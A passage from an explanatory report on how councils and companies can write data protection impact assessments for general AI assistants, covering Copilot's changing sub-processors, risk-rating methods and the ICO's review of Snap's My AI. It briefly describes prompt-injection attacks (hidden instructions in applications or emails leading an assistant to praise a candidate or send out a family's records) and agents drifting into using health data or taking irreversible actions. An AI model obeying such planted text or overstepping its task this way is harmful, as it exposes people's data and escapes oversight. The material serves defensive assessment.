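The developer has to keep giving users some information after the sale. If a person has the right to have their data removed from a model, the CNIL expects a developer that still holds the training data to retrain the model by default. The developer can handle several requests together and may take up to three months. It must then share the new version with users and require them by contract to use only updated versions. If retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL recommends alternatives such as filters, which the developer must show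 to be effective.

### A DPIA written by the seller

Suppliers can also write much of the customer's DPIA. Microsoft offers four templates, with separate versions for companies and public bodies for both Office 365 and its assistant Copilot, according to *Microsoft releases privacy aids for M365 and Copilot* on the German technology news site heise. Heise reports that Microsoft consulted the Bavarian and Hessian data protection authorities on an accompanying kit of sample documents, but does not report that either authority approved the DPIA templates.

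The public-sector version for Copilot is Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment*, which broadly follows a sample form from the Irish regulator. Microsoft combines instructions to the customer with "illustrative examples" written in the customer's own voice. The examples already cover:

- how Copilot works and which data it handles;
- the purposes and the legal basis;
- necessity;
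- the contract, security and transfers abroad;
- seven areas of risk, with measures to reduce them.

The customer has to add the launch date, the exceptions that allow it to process special categories of data, the likelihood and severity of every risk, the advice of its data protection officer and the final approval. Microsoft also tells customers to adapt the examples and warns that they remain responsible for the result.

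The descriptive parts are valuable because few councils could work out for themselves which diagnostic data Copilot sends to Microsoft, or how long Microsoft keeps files after a subscription ends. The parts that require judgement are weaker. In the example answer on necessity, the customer states that "there are no other less intrusive means to achieve the same outcomes" as Copilot. No narrower tool could achieve all the same outcomes, just as none could fully meet the council's purpose of "helping staff with their work". One of the five supporting reasons is that Copilot gives more relevant help by drawing on the user's recent emails, calendar and documents, but this is also what makes it intrusive.

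The seven risk areas, all familiar to software suppliers, are breach notification, outside attackers, staff seeing files they should not, service interruptions, gaps in the logs, badly configured cloud policies, and the loss or leakage of data. None covers wrong or unfair answers about a person. Microsoft discusses inaccurate answers earlier in the document and includes example text promising training and human checks, but the customer never has to rate the likelihood or severity of such answers. A council that completed only the existing rows would not rate the risk of a sentence missing from a social worker's summary.

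Microsoft instructs customers to record how they will seek the views of the people affected, but in its example the customer has only reviewed Microsoft's own documents and carried out a risk assessment. Microsoft also suggests that customers speak to their Microsoft contact before they consult a regulator about remaining high risks. This may clear up a misunderstanding about the product, but it also gives Microsoft, as the seller, a chance to reassure the customer before the regulator hears of the problem.

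Microsoft has an interest in the outcome, since it loses a sale if a DPIA ends in a refusal. But the template contains no evidence that it has misdescribed Copilot, and leaving suppliers out would force customers to guess. The sensible course is for customers to take the facts from the supplier and write the sections on necessity, risk and the decision from scratch. Large customers can also share the work, as the Dutch government and SURF, the country's education IT cooperative, do by assessing Copilot on behalf of many public bodies. De Ranitz gives Microsoft's own account of their latest reassessment in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*.

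### When one company has two roles

A company that trains a model and also runs it for customers is a controller for the training and usually a processor for its customers' files. *DPIA considerations for dual-role AI providers*, an opinion piece by Prystai for a privacy professionals' association, treats training and providing the service as separate processing that may need separate DPIAs. The two affect different people, because the training data came from the public while the service mostly handles its users' data. Prystai thinks the company can reuse findings from the training DPIA in the service DPIA, since people may still be able to extract training data once the model is in use.

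That advice suits a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public, because the company is the controller for both activities and can see both assessments. The council is in a worse position. Its supplier may have the study of memorised data that the council needs, but the supplier made that study as a controller, so Article 28 does not clearly require it to share the results.

The roles can also change within one product. Microsoft says it is the processor for Copilot, except for some "optional connected experiences", such as web search, where it can be a controller. Administrators can switch these off. Microsoft also collects feedback when a user clicks a thumbs-down button, and uses it to improve Copilot but not to train the underlying models. This feedback may include the prompt, the answer and samples of related content, so a social worker who reports a bad summary could send Microsoft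 details of a family. The council can disable feedback too, but someone must first examine the product feature by feature.

### When nobody is supplying the model

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. If the council runs such a model on its own computers, no outside company handles its files as a processor, so nobody has a duty under Article 28 to help with its DPIA.

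The CNIL's solution is for developers of open models to publish their DPIAs. The council would have a particular reason to read one, because the CNIL considers an organisation that stores a model that has memorised personal data to be processing those data itself. Downloading the model could therefore make the council responsible for information about people it has never dealt with. If the developer has published nothing, the council can test the model for memorised data, but without the training data it can only guess what to look for.

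The developer may also not know who is using the model. The CNIL suggests tracing downloads and using licence terms to pass on corrections and deletions. This works only while the developer maintains the model and users respond.

However, an open-weight model changes only when the council changes it. If the council tests the model on closed social care cases in March, the results still describe the same model in September. Customers of an online service usually don't have that assurance.

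### When the supplier changes the product

Under Article 28, a processor needs the controller's written authorisation to hire a sub-processor. Cloud contracts commonly include a general authorisation given in advance. The processor must then tell the controller about any new sub-processor and give it the chance to object, and a controller that does not object is treated as having accepted. This can satisfy Article 28, but the controller still has to review its DPIA if the risk has changed.

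Copilot shows how quickly this can happen. Microsoft made Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a sub-processor for Copilot and switched the models on by default for most commercial customers from 7 January 2026. It left them off in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), which includes Switzerland and Norway. At the time, Claude ran outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process European customers' data within the EU and EFTA.

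In the spring Microsoft added "flex routing", which lets Copilot's models process requests outside the boundary when demand is high. Microsoft says these periods are usually short. The setting was on by default for EU and EFTA customers from 17 April, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing*, although it may have been off for large, educational and public-sector customers.

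On 5 November, Microsoft executive Lamanna announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) that Claude would move inside the boundary by the end of the year. The models were then still off by default in the EU and EFTA. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's post for IT administrators, *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026), reported that Microsoft would switch them on for those customers on 9 December unless an administrator had disabled them. Administrators can still turn them off afterwards.

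Moving Claude inside the boundary probably reduces the risk from transfers abroad. But an EU council that signed its DPIA in October, with Claude switched off, would have a new sub-processor and a new model by mid-December without having decided to add either. If it had used Microsoft's example text, its DPIA would name Microsoft's Irish subsidiary and refer to an online list of sub-processors. That text would still be accurate even though nobody at the council had assessed Anthropic.

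Enabling some of the more advanced Claude models is a bigger change, because Anthropic stores the data itself, outside Microsoft's data protection terms. These models are off by default everywhere. According to the *Copilot* article by the Swiss IT firm Cyberdine Systems, an administrator who enables them changes whom the organisation has a contract with. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, content flagged for possible misuse for up to two years, and the related safety scores for up to seven. Changing this one setting would make the council's DPIA wrong about the processor, the contract and the retention period.

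Article 28 requires notice of new sub-processors, but not of a new version of a model from a company already on the list. For the social worker's summaries, a new version could matter more to the people in the files than a new company, because the council ran its tests on closed cases with the old model. The council would need a contract that promises notice of model changes and, ideally, time to repeat the tests.

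Microsoft advises customers to review their DPIAs when the processing changes substantially, and to follow its product roadmap and its online message centre for administrators. It lists new features, integrations and regions as examples of such changes, but not a replacement model or a new sub-processor. Microsoft also makes customers solely responsible for using the latest documents.

These notices usually go to the IT department, while the data protection officer keeps the DPIA. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?* (2026), written for administrators after the flex routing change, advises them to involve the data protection officer or legal team. It notes that the settings are easy to change for anyone who knows about them, but that building a process to catch the next change in time is harder.

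## How can risks be rated when the uses are not known in advance?

Once the council has settled its purposes and collected what information it can from its supplier, it has to rate the likelihood and severity of each risk. A controller normally multiplies the two ratings, or looks them up in a grid, to get an overall level such as low, medium or high.

The company that checks its payroll for fraud can rate the risks fairly well. It can estimate their likelihood from its trial on old payrolls, which shows how many honest employees the program flags, and their severity from what happens to someone who comes under suspicion.

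The council cannot rate likelihood or severity from the software alone. How often the assistant is wrong about a person depends on what staff ask it to do, and the harm depends on who that person is and what the council does with the answer. But the EDPB's form gives each risk one row, with one likelihood, one severity and one resulting level. Another column is for "modulating factors" that raise or lower the level, such as a very large number of data subjects or people in a dependent position. The council can use that column only if it knows which factors apply, and the same assistant may handle children's files in one office and road signs in another.

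### Normal operation, failures and attacks

Before rating risks, the controller draws up the template's two lists of threats. One covers threats that exist even when everything works as planned, and the EDPB gives long retention periods and unique identifiers as typical sources. The other covers what can go wrong, including malfunctions, wrong settings, staff errors, insider abuse and outside attacks. This second list must cover at least unlawful access to data, unwanted changes to data and the disappearance of data.

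The controller rates the threats from both lists in the same table. It draws up the list of normal-operation threats before the proportionality test, in which it weighs those effects on people against the benefits of the processing. If the council records a threat only as a possible malfunction, it may never ask whether the assistant's benefits justify that threat.

Most of the main risks of a general assistant belong on both lists:

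| Risk | In normal operation | Through failure or attack |
|---|---|---|
| False statements about people | The model writes a fluent sentence that is wrong, although nothing has broken | The search tool retrieves an outdated file, or one about someone else |
| Exposure of files that staff could technically open but never found | The assistant searches everything the user may open, as designed | Someone set the permissions wrongly years ago |
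| Leakage of training data | An ordinary question brings up a detail about a real person that the model memorised | An attacker writes prompts meant to extract such details |
| Inferences about health or beliefs | A summary of someone's calendar and absences suggests an illness | A user breaks the rules and asks the assistant to guess a colleague's religion |
| Reliance on outputs in decisions | A manager reads a draft, finds it plausible and signs it | Staff skip a check that the council requires |
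| Hidden instructions in documents | Rare, since somebody usually has to plant them | The assistant reads a document and treats text inside it as a command |

A language model produces some false statements even when it is working as its developer built it, and no repair will remove them all. They are the easiest risk to misclassify because people tend to think of them as faults. The CNIL considers invented content about real people a particularly important risk of generative AI because it can damage their reputations. The council should therefore expect some false statements and weigh them against the benefits.

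Old file permissions belong on both lists, because the EDPB names wrong access rights as a typical source of failure, and the assistant makes them matter every day even when it works correctly. The council has to fix the permissions and decide whether the assistant should search those folders at all.

Sensitive inferences are hard to spot because an assistant can make them without using a sensitive file. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025) gives the example of a travel assistant that could reveal a user's health condition through their travel patterns. A council assistant could similarly infer one from a calendar that shows the same free afternoon every second week and a message about hospital parking. The council could then be processing health data in a use it had listed as diary management.

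How much staff rely on a model's outputs depends on the workplace as much as on the model. The CNIL warns that staff may be unable to check a result if the developer has not provided a way to do so, such as a confidence score. It also warns that staff may not feel free to contradict the system, for example because of pressure from their superiors. An assessor who tests only the software will miss both problems.

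Hidden instructions, which security specialists call prompt injection, are the clearest case of an attack. A job applicant could add a line in white text telling any AI system that reads the application to describe the candidate as outstanding. A more harmful line could tell the assistant to copy other files into its reply. Barberá wrote in early 2025 that no measure against prompt injection was foolproof, and recommended filtering inputs, watching for abnormal behaviour and limiting how much users can enter.

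Some effects on people do not belong in a likelihood table because they are certain. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) makes this point in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). If an organisation lawfully records all of a person's communications, the effect on that person is certain. The AEPD calls this a "critical impact" and wants the controller to judge whether it is proportionate, or to change the processing to make it proportionate. Logging every prompt that council staff type has an impact of this kind. The council can still rate the possible theft of that log as a risk.

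### What one error rate hides

A single rating for false statements would mislead the council, as a hypothetical calculation shows. If each of its 2,000 staff makes 10 requests a day on 220 working days, they make 4.4 million requests a year. If 1% of the answers contain a statement about an identifiable person, that makes 44,000 statements.

Of these statements, 95% appear in routine letters, and 1% of those are wrong. The other 5% appear in staff appraisals, which are harder to write because they involve judging a person's work, and 20% of those are wrong. The letters contain 418 errors and the appraisals 440, a total of 858, or about 2% of all the statements.

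Appraisals account for only one statement in twenty but more than half of the errors, so an average of 2% may make the risk look more acceptable than it is. Errors in appraisals also do more harm. A resident who receives a letter with the wrong appointment time can phone the council, but an employee whose appraisal wrongly mentions missed deadlines may lose a pay rise and may never learn that the sentence came from an AI system.

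Now suppose that the personnel department sends round a reminder that the assistant can help with appraisals, and that their share of the statements rises to 10%:

| | Appraisals are 5% of statements | Appraisals are 10% of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements in letters | 41,800 | 39,600 |
| Errors in letters (1%) | 418 | 396 |
| Statements in appraisals | 2,200 | 4,400 |
| Errors in appraisals (20%) | 440 | 880 |
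| All errors | 858 | 1,276 |
| Average error rate | 2.0% | 2.9% |

Errors in appraisals have doubled, although the supplier has not changed the model and the council has not changed any settings. The average error rate has risen by less than one percentage point, which a council using a five-level scale would probably not notice. The council should then review its DPIA, but the only sign of the change is in the prompts staff type.

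The likelihood also depends on what the council counts. In the original example, 858 errors in 4.4 million requests is about one in 5,000, which most people would call unlikely. The rate is one in 50 among statements about people, and one in five within appraisals. If no employee had more than one of these errors, 440 of the 2,000 staff, or 22%, would have a false statement in an appraisal within a year. A council could honestly pick whichever figure gives a rating of "low", but the share of staff affected is the most relevant because the assessment is about risks to people.

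At this scale the council should expect the assistant to make about four false statements every working day, so it also makes little sense to ask how likely it is ever to make one. The council does not know whom these statements will concern, but it knows that there will be some, much as the AEPD's controller knows that it is recording people's communications. The council would do better to estimate how many errors there will be and in which kinds of document, and then decide whether the benefits justify them.

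### Scoring by formula

Isabel Barberá's report for the EDPB's pool of outside experts offers a more detailed way to rate risks. The views in it are the author's own, and it is meant to supplement a DPIA, not replace one.

To rate probability, the assessor gives the system a score from 1 to 4 on each of seven criteria:

- how often people use the system;
- whether they use it in sensitive or high-stakes settings;
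- how often similar systems have failed;
- outside conditions, such as political instability or gaps in regulation;
- how robust the system is;
- the quality of its data;
- the skill of the people who oversee it.

The assessor averages the scores. An average of up to 1.5 counts as unlikely, up to 2.5 as low, up to 3.5 as high, and above 3.5 as very high. Barberá also allows a weighted average.

The assessor scores severity on eleven criteria, including the sensitivity of the data, the vulnerability of the people, the number affected and whether the harm can be undone. Seven of these are "stoppers", and the highest score on any stopper sets the severity, whatever the average. The assessor then looks up the likelihood and severity levels in a grid to find the risk rating.

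Barberá gives the invented example of a customer chatbot for a company that sells kitchen equipment. The example has eight risks, including a data breach, unlawful reuse of data and harm to customers' fundamental rights. Their average probability scores are all between 2 and 2.3, which is low. Each risk also scores 3 on the stopper for the nature of the right affected, which makes its severity significant. All eight are therefore rated high. With the company's safeguards, the remaining risk is medium, which is still more than the company has decided to accept.

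The scores are fictitious, so they do not show how often real assessments end this way, but they do show that the method can fail to distinguish between risks. Assessors rate risks partly to decide which to deal with first, and eight identical ratings do not help the company do that. It could still compare the individual scores, which differ slightly.

A general assistant causes problems for both halves of the method. In the example, the score for harm to customers' rights is exactly 2, the average of seven scores that include a 1 for use in sensitive settings. If the company began to use the same chatbot in a highly sensitive setting, the 1 would become a 4, but the average would rise only to 2.43 and the probability would still be low. Averaging can hide a change in use, just as the council's 2% hid the appraisals.

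The stoppers cause the opposite problem. Children and special categories of data both score 4, the maximum, and the council's assistant can access files that involve both. In Barberá's grid, maximum severity makes the risk "very high" at every probability level, even "unlikely". If the council rated the assistant as a whole, the planner's committee report would therefore get the same rating as the child protection file, and making the assistant more accurate could not lower it.

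This second result may be less of a defect than it looks. The EDPB likewise warns that a risk may be unacceptable if its consequences could be extremely serious, even if the controller expects it to happen rarely. A council that gets "very high" for everything can respond by blocking the assistant's access to the child protection files or by assessing their use separately. But the council could have decided this from what it already knew about its files, and the rating doesn't help it assess the remaining uses.

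Barberá's three worked examples all have a limited purpose. They are the kitchen company's chatbot, a school system that recommends exercises to pupils, and an assistant that books travel and keeps a diary. Barberá identifies risks from a system's intended purpose and context, because risks often arise when people use a system in unintended ways. The method can therefore help only after the council has separated its uses.

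### Rating scenarios

In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) propose a layered "what-if" analysis that divides a broad scenario into more specific ones. In their example, the broad scenario is police use of AI, and the specific ones are facial recognition, predictive policing and the evaluation of evidence, each of which affects different rights. For each specific scenario, the assessor asks which legal duties the system might breach and which rights it might harm.

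Ferrigno and colleagues also apply this to general-purpose models. For the most powerful of these models, an assessor has to examine all the scenarios for high-risk systems, plus additional ones. The framework is qualitative and conceptual, and they leave a formal model for future work.

The obvious objection is that the list of scenarios for a general assistant never ends. The council does not need a complete list, though. It can stop dividing a scenario when further detail would no longer change the rating. A letter about bin collections and a letter about library hours involve similar data and similar harm, so one row can cover both. "Summarising documents" needs at least two rows, because a committee report and a family's case notes differ so much. The council might end up with four:

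- documents that contain hardly any personal data;
- routine letters to residents and staff;
- documents that evaluate a person, such as appraisals;
- files about children, health or social care.

The rows resemble the groups of files and tasks that the council sorted for its purposes table, so it can reuse much of that work. It can rate the severity of each row with some confidence because it knows whose data are in the files. Likelihood is harder to rate and requires some evidence about how the assistant performs. Some uses will fit none of the rows. The council has no basis for rating those, and should either forbid them or require staff to ask first.

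### What tests can supply before launch

The kitchen company in Barberá's example sets numerical limits before it will accept the chatbot. The risk that someone could re-identify a person from the data must stay below 1%, and so must the success rates of membership inference and model inversion attacks. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct training data from the model's answers. The company also rejects datasets in which more than 5% of the entries are wrong. Barberá notes that few evaluations are available at the design stage, so the company can set these limits before it has results to compare with them.

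A DPIA that quotes a 1% limit on membership inference should define what the limit measures. To test for membership inference, a developer can take some records that were in the training data and an equal number that were not, and have an attacker guess which is which. Random guesses would be right about half the time, so the 1% cannot be a limit on the share of correct guesses. It has to mean something narrower, such as the share of training records that the attacker can identify with near certainty.

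The test for memorised text is simpler. The developer gives the model the beginnings of many documents from the training data, including some that contain names, addresses or phone numbers, and checks whether the model continues them word for word. Only a developer that holds the training data can do this properly.

The strength of the evidence from a test depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a developer makes 300 attempts to extract personal data and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, there would be a 5% chance that all 300 would fail, so the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. A 1% rate across the council's 4.4 million requests would mean 44,000 leaks. To support a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. The council's staff are not attackers, so the real rate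 of leaks should be much lower, but the test does not measure how much lower.

The council can do its own testing for accuracy about named people by extending its test on closed social care cases to the letters and appraisals that other staff would ask for. The test should include difficult cases, such as two residents with the same name or a file that someone later corrected.

Equal samples of letters and appraisals are much more useful to the council than one overall score, even though the overall score looks more like real use. If the council checks 1,000 statements in the same proportions as in the example, only 50 will come from appraisals. If 10 of those contain errors, the true error rate for appraisals could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. If it checks 500 statements of each kind and finds 100 errors in the appraisals, the range narrows to about 17% to 24%. The council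 also gets separate rates for letters and appraisals, and can recalculate the overall rate whenever the proportions change.

In privacy red-teaming, testers act like attackers or nosy colleagues. They might log in with a housing clerk's account and try to get personnel files out of the assistant, ask it to guess who in a team is pregnant, or hide instructions in a test document and see whether it follows them. The council can plant invented files with unusual names so that it notices at once if their contents appear. The CNIL lists simulated attacks among the checks that can reveal errors or biases against particular people or groups. Barberá suggests that assessors turn the threats they have already identified into such tests, and the council could do this with its two lists.

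Red-teaming finds weaknesses but does not measure how common they are, because testers choose the requests most likely to cause trouble. If they find nothing, the system may be safe, or the testers may not have thought of the right requests. Some tests still give the council a firm result, such as whether the housing clerk's account can reach the personnel files through the assistant. The council can repeat that test after every change in permissions.

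Finally, the council should repeat the same request several times, since a language model can give different answers to identical questions. Suppose two assistants each make errors in 5% of summaries. The first always fails on the same 5% of cases, perhaps those with handwritten notes. The second has a 5% chance of failing on any case each time it runs. If the council runs 200 cases once, it will see about 10 errors from either assistant.

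If the council runs every case ten times, it can tell the two assistants apart. The first gets 190 cases right in all ten runs, while the second does so for only about 120. The council could catch many of the second assistant's errors by asking twice and comparing the answers. This would not work for the first assistant, because it would repeat its errors, so the council should keep handwritten files away from it.

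The council can use these tests to measure how often the assistant fails at a given task, on given files, with a given version of the model, but not to predict how often staff will give it that task or whether a manager will check an appraisal or just sign it. Barberá considers only evaluation in real use, as opposed to a controlled setting, able to show a system's actual impact. Barberá also cautions that current automated measurements are often unreliable and need human review alongside them.

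A pilot fills part of this gap. The CNIL accepts that some risks can be reassessed after a period of adjustment under real conditions, and expects the controller to update its DPIA accordingly. But a small pilot may contain few of the uses that matter. If 100 staff used the council's assistant for 20 working days, they would make 20,000 requests and get 200 statements about identifiable people, 10 of them in appraisals. If 20% of such statements were wrong, there would still be about a one in nine chance that all 10 were correct. A pilot held outside the appraisal season would produce no appraisal statements to check.

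After launch, the council can combine the error rates from its tests with counts of how often staff use the assistant for letters and for appraisals. To get those counts from the logs, a person or software has to read what employees type and sort it into categories. Doing this regularly is a form of monitoring, so the council would have to include it in the same DPIA. The council could reduce the intrusion by having software do the counting and store only the totals.

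### When the assistant chooses its own steps

So far, each request to the council's assistant has produced one answer for a person to read. An assistant that works as an agent also chooses and carries out the steps towards a goal. According to the law firm Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*, four data protection authorities published documents on agents between November 2025 and March 2026: the European Data Protection Supervisor (which oversees the EU's own institutions), the ICO, the AEPD and the Turkish authority.

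Agents make it harder to predict which data will be used, as well as for what purpose. Suppose a council officer asks an agent to arrange a meeting about a tenant's complaint. The agent might open the complaint, look for earlier ones, read the diaries of four colleagues, find a note about one colleague's medical leave, and email everyone to explain why that colleague cannot attend. The officer did not ask for any of these steps individually. A DPIA that described the use as "arranging meetings" would have missed the use of the tenant's complaint history and the colleague's health information.

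The AEPD calls this kind of departure a drift in the reasoning process. It warns that an agent may process more data than it needs, infer new categories of data about people, rely on outdated information or take irreversible actions. The agent may also make automated decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR restricts because they have legal or similarly significant effects. The AEPD groups threats in roughly the same way as the EDPB. It lists 15 headings under authorised processing, including automation bias, excessive retention and a lack of control over the agent's reasoning, and three under unauthorised processing, including prompt injection. Most of its concerns about agents would therefore remain even without an attack.

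If an agent needs ten steps for a task and gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes about 90% of tasks without an error, provided that the errors are independent and it does not correct them. A council that found 1% of single answers wrong in testing might therefore see mistakes in about one in ten such tasks. Agents often check their own work, which helps, but an agent with a long-term memory can store an error and use it again. The AEPD warns that in systems of several agents, biased decisions could spread over thousands of runs before anyone detects them.

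According to the AEPD, an organisation may use one type of agent in several kinds of processing, only some of which need a DPIA. An organisation that already has a DPIA for one of these should review it when adding the agent. The AEPD insists that using an agent is never a purpose in itself, so the controller still has to assess the work that the agent does. The authority also requires controllers to repeat risk management whenever they introduce an agent, because doing so at least changes the nature of the processing.

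In a report setting out its early thoughts on agentic AI, the ICO warns that organisations may set purposes too broadly to make room for open-ended tasks, and that agents may use more data than a task requires or infer sensitive facts unintentionally. It concludes that the choice of which data and tools an agent can reach, and which controls surround it, affects how the law applies. In its view, a badly built agent might have no clear purpose, be connected to databases it does not need, or lack any way for people to monitor and stop it. The Dutch regulator warned in February 2026 of serious security and data protection risks from highly autonomous agents with broad access to systems, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*.

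*ICO tech futures report agentic AI* (2026), a note by the British law firm Lewis Silkin, advises organisations to add an AI agent's autonomy, its wider access, possible inferences about special categories of data and any human involvement to their DPIA templates. It also advises them to set a specific purpose for each processing activity and not to choose a broad one just because the agent can do many things.

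The council can assess an agent's access and powers before it knows the tasks. The AEPD recommends a minimum test called the Rule of 2, which security engineers first wrote for web browsers in 2021 and others later adapted to agents. The test concerns three properties:

- the agent processes material that the organisation does not control, such as incoming email;
- it has access to sensitive information;
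- it can act automatically, for example by sending a message or changing a file.

An agent may have any two of these properties without human supervision, but not all three. Suppose the council wants an agent to answer residents' emails. Anyone can write to the council, so the first property applies. If the agent can also open social care files and send replies on its own, a stranger could hide an instruction in an email and receive a family's records in return. The council therefore has to remove one of the properties. It can have an officer approve every reply, keep the agent away from sensitive files, or restrict it to material the council can guarantee is safe, though the agent could then no longer answer emails from the public.

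The council can apply this test without a list of uses, because it depends only on what the agent can read and do. Most other parts of a risk assessment are weaker for a general-purpose system. But the AEPD describes the test as a starting point focused on cybersecurity. A controller still has to consider whether the data are accurate and up to date, whether the agent uses only what it needs, and how its actions affect people. An agent with no access to sensitive files could pass the test and still send a resident a false demand for unpaid tax.

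Human approval also has to involve a real check of each reply. If an officer has to approve 200 replies a day in two hours, each one gets 36 seconds, which is hardly enough to read the email and the reply, let alone check the file. The AEPD lists both automation bias and shifting all responsibility to the user or a human supervisor as threats. The council would therefore have to rate the approval step as well, and could test it by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the officer catches.

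## What happened when regulators examined assessments of general chatbots?

The council and its DPIA are invented, but Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, had to defend a real DPIA for its general chatbot, My AI. My AI responds to text, pictures and voice notes on almost any subject. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined five versions of Snap's assessment and gave its reasons in *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024).

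When a user writes to My AI, Snap passes the message to OpenAI, whose GPT models generate the reply. Snap also sends the user's recent messages, an indication of whether the user is under 18, the user's city if they have shared their location, and Snap's own instructions to the model. If the message suggests that the user wants to buy something, Snap shares it with Microsoft, which supplies an advertisement to include in the reply. Snap is the controller, and OpenAI and Microsoft are its processors.

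### Five versions in nine months

Snap began to consider a generative AI feature in January 2023. Its first DPIA was dated 24 February, and three days later it launched My AI for subscribers to Snapchat+, the paid version of the app. A second DPIA followed on 13 April, and Snap opened My AI to all its UK users on 19 April. Snap had asked the ICO for a meeting in March, but they did not meet until 20 April, the day after the wider launch.

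Snap did not want to hand over the DPIA. It said it was still updating the document and offered to answer eight general questions from an ICO blog post instead. On 19 May the ICO formally demanded every version, and by 5 June it had full copies of all four, the latest dated 26 May. Snap later said that its detailed privacy and risk analysis was in separate internal documents.

On 6 October the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice, proposing to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until Snap had revised the DPIA and the ICO had confirmed in writing that the revised version complied. Snap sent a fifth version on 22 November and argued its case at a hearing in December. My AI stayed available throughout the process, and on 21 May 2024 the ICO decided that the fifth version met the requirements of Article 35 and that there were no grounds for an enforcement notice.

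### What the first four versions lacked

The ICO went through the four contents that Article 35(7) requires and compared the fifth version with the earlier ones.

| Required content | What the ICO provisionally found missing from versions 1 to 4 | What satisfied it in version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the processing and its purposes | How Snap used messages for advertising and personalisation; how long it kept data; which sensitive data it handled; public concerns about generative AI | The steps from message to answer; the data that went to OpenAI and Microsoft; retention periods; user numbers; a section on context |
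| Necessity and proportionality | How generative AI changed the data that people shared, compared with a search function | A comparison with ordinary online search services; details of the legal grounds |
| Risks | Advertising to users aged 13 to 17; sensitive data on a large scale; users' poor grasp of a new technology | Seven risks with reasons for each rating; a separate assessment for users aged 13 to 17 |
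| Safeguards | Extra measures for teenagers in versions 1 and 2; a reason for dropping a warning; an explanation of internal policies | Specific measures for teenagers; a revised notice to users; named limits on access and storage |

Snap could have filled most of the gaps in the first row before launch through ordinary record-keeping. The fifth version describes text answers to text, text answers to pictures and picture answers to pictures separately, because the data take a different route in each case. Snap keeps written conversations until the user deletes them or closes the account, and keeps technical records such as IP addresses for up to 180 days. Snap could establish all of this without knowing what anyone would ask the chatbot.

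Snap gave four purposes: to provide a personalised My AI, to improve the service, to deliver advertisements related to the conversation, and to keep the feature safe and secure. The ICO accepted these as part of a systematic description of the processing. The advertising purpose is fairly specific, since it explains why Microsoft receives some messages and why the contract forbids Microsoft from building profiles from them. The first purpose is little more than the name of the product, and would cover both a request for a restaurant and a conversation about a bereavement. The ICO has warned developers about broad purposes, but here it judged only whether the DPIA described the processing, not whether each purpose was specific enough under the purpose limitation rule.

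The ICO assessed necessity less strictly than its own guidance suggests. The guidance includes the usual question about alternatives, but the decision focused on whether Snap had considered how a chatbot differs from a search box, and the ICO found that it now had. The ICO did not discuss any comparison between My AI and a less intrusive version, such as one without "Memories", the summaries of past conversations that My AI uses to recall facts about a user. Snap may have made such a comparison, since the ICO did not discuss every part of the DPIA.

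Snap also concluded that people would, if anything, be more cautious with My AI than with a search service. This is doubtful because Snap had promoted the idea of My AI as an "AI best friend", and people tell their friends more than they type into a search box. The ICO said it was not judging whether the conclusion was reasonable. It cited a High Court case on police facial recognition, in which the judges asked whether the controller had used "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration", a test that two companies could pass with opposite conclusions.

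### Sensitive data and teenage users

A user can make My AI process health data just by mentioning an illness. Snap acknowledged in the fifth version of its assessment that conversations might reveal users' health, sex life, ethnicity, politics, religion, trade union membership or criminal record. The ICO had evidence that this was already happening, including a log of problems with My AI's answers between April and June 2023.

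The ICO accepted that Snap could not prevent people from volunteering sensitive data, and credited it for recognising this in the DPIA. This is a helpful precedent for anyone assessing a general assistant. A controller does not have to promise to keep sensitive data out of a free-text box, but it has to plan for people entering them. Snap treated these data mainly as a security risk, because a leak or unauthorised use would do more harm if the conversations were sensitive.

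Snap's ratings are harder to follow. For the risk of receiving sensitive data, it rated the likelihood "probable", the severity "significant" and the overall risk "medium". For the risk that teenagers would see unsuitable content, the same likelihood and severity ratings produced an overall rating of "high". Perhaps "probable" referred to the data arriving in the first case and to harm following in the second. The ICO did not comment on the difference. It redacted parts of its decision, and the published text includes no measured rate of harmful answers. It praised Snap for now giving reasons for its ratings, which had been only single words in a table in earlier versions of the assessment.

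People aged 13 to 17 made up about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily users in the UK, according to figures Snap supplied in 2024, but about 35.5% of My AI's daily users between 1 March and 18 April 2023, when only subscribers could use it. Snap wrote in its first two DPIAs that the risks were "compounded" for this age group but listed no extra safeguards for it.

For the fifth version, Snap worked through the 15 principles of the ICO's code for online services that children use. It described several measures:

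- Snap takes the lower of a user's stated age and the age it infers, and tells OpenAI's model to answer accordingly.
- Parents can see whether their teenager is talking to My AI, and later gained a switch to turn it off.
- My AI refuses to write essays.
- The notice that users see when they first open the chatbot tells teenagers to ask an adult if they are unsure about an answer.

With these and other measures, Snap lowered its rating for the risk of unsuitable content from "high" to "medium", and for the risk that teenagers would not understand how it uses their data from "high" to "low".

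That notice also shows how a DPIA can stop matching the product. Snap had relied on its warning not to share confidential or sensitive information as a safeguard, but it then removed the warning from the notice, leaving it on a support page, and did not record why. The review changed what users saw as well as the paperwork. Snap issued a revised notice for iPhones on 18 December 2023 and for Android phones four days later.

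Snap made its assessment of My AI specific by describing groups of users, types of data and the route the data take, without having to list the chatbot's uses. The council could similarly sort its files by the people in them. But Snap had an easier task, because My AI's answers mostly go back to the person who asked, while the council's assistant writes about residents who never see the conversation. The last of the seven risks Snap listed concerns people whom users mention, and none covers the possibility that the GPT model repeats personal data from its training.

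### The word "high"

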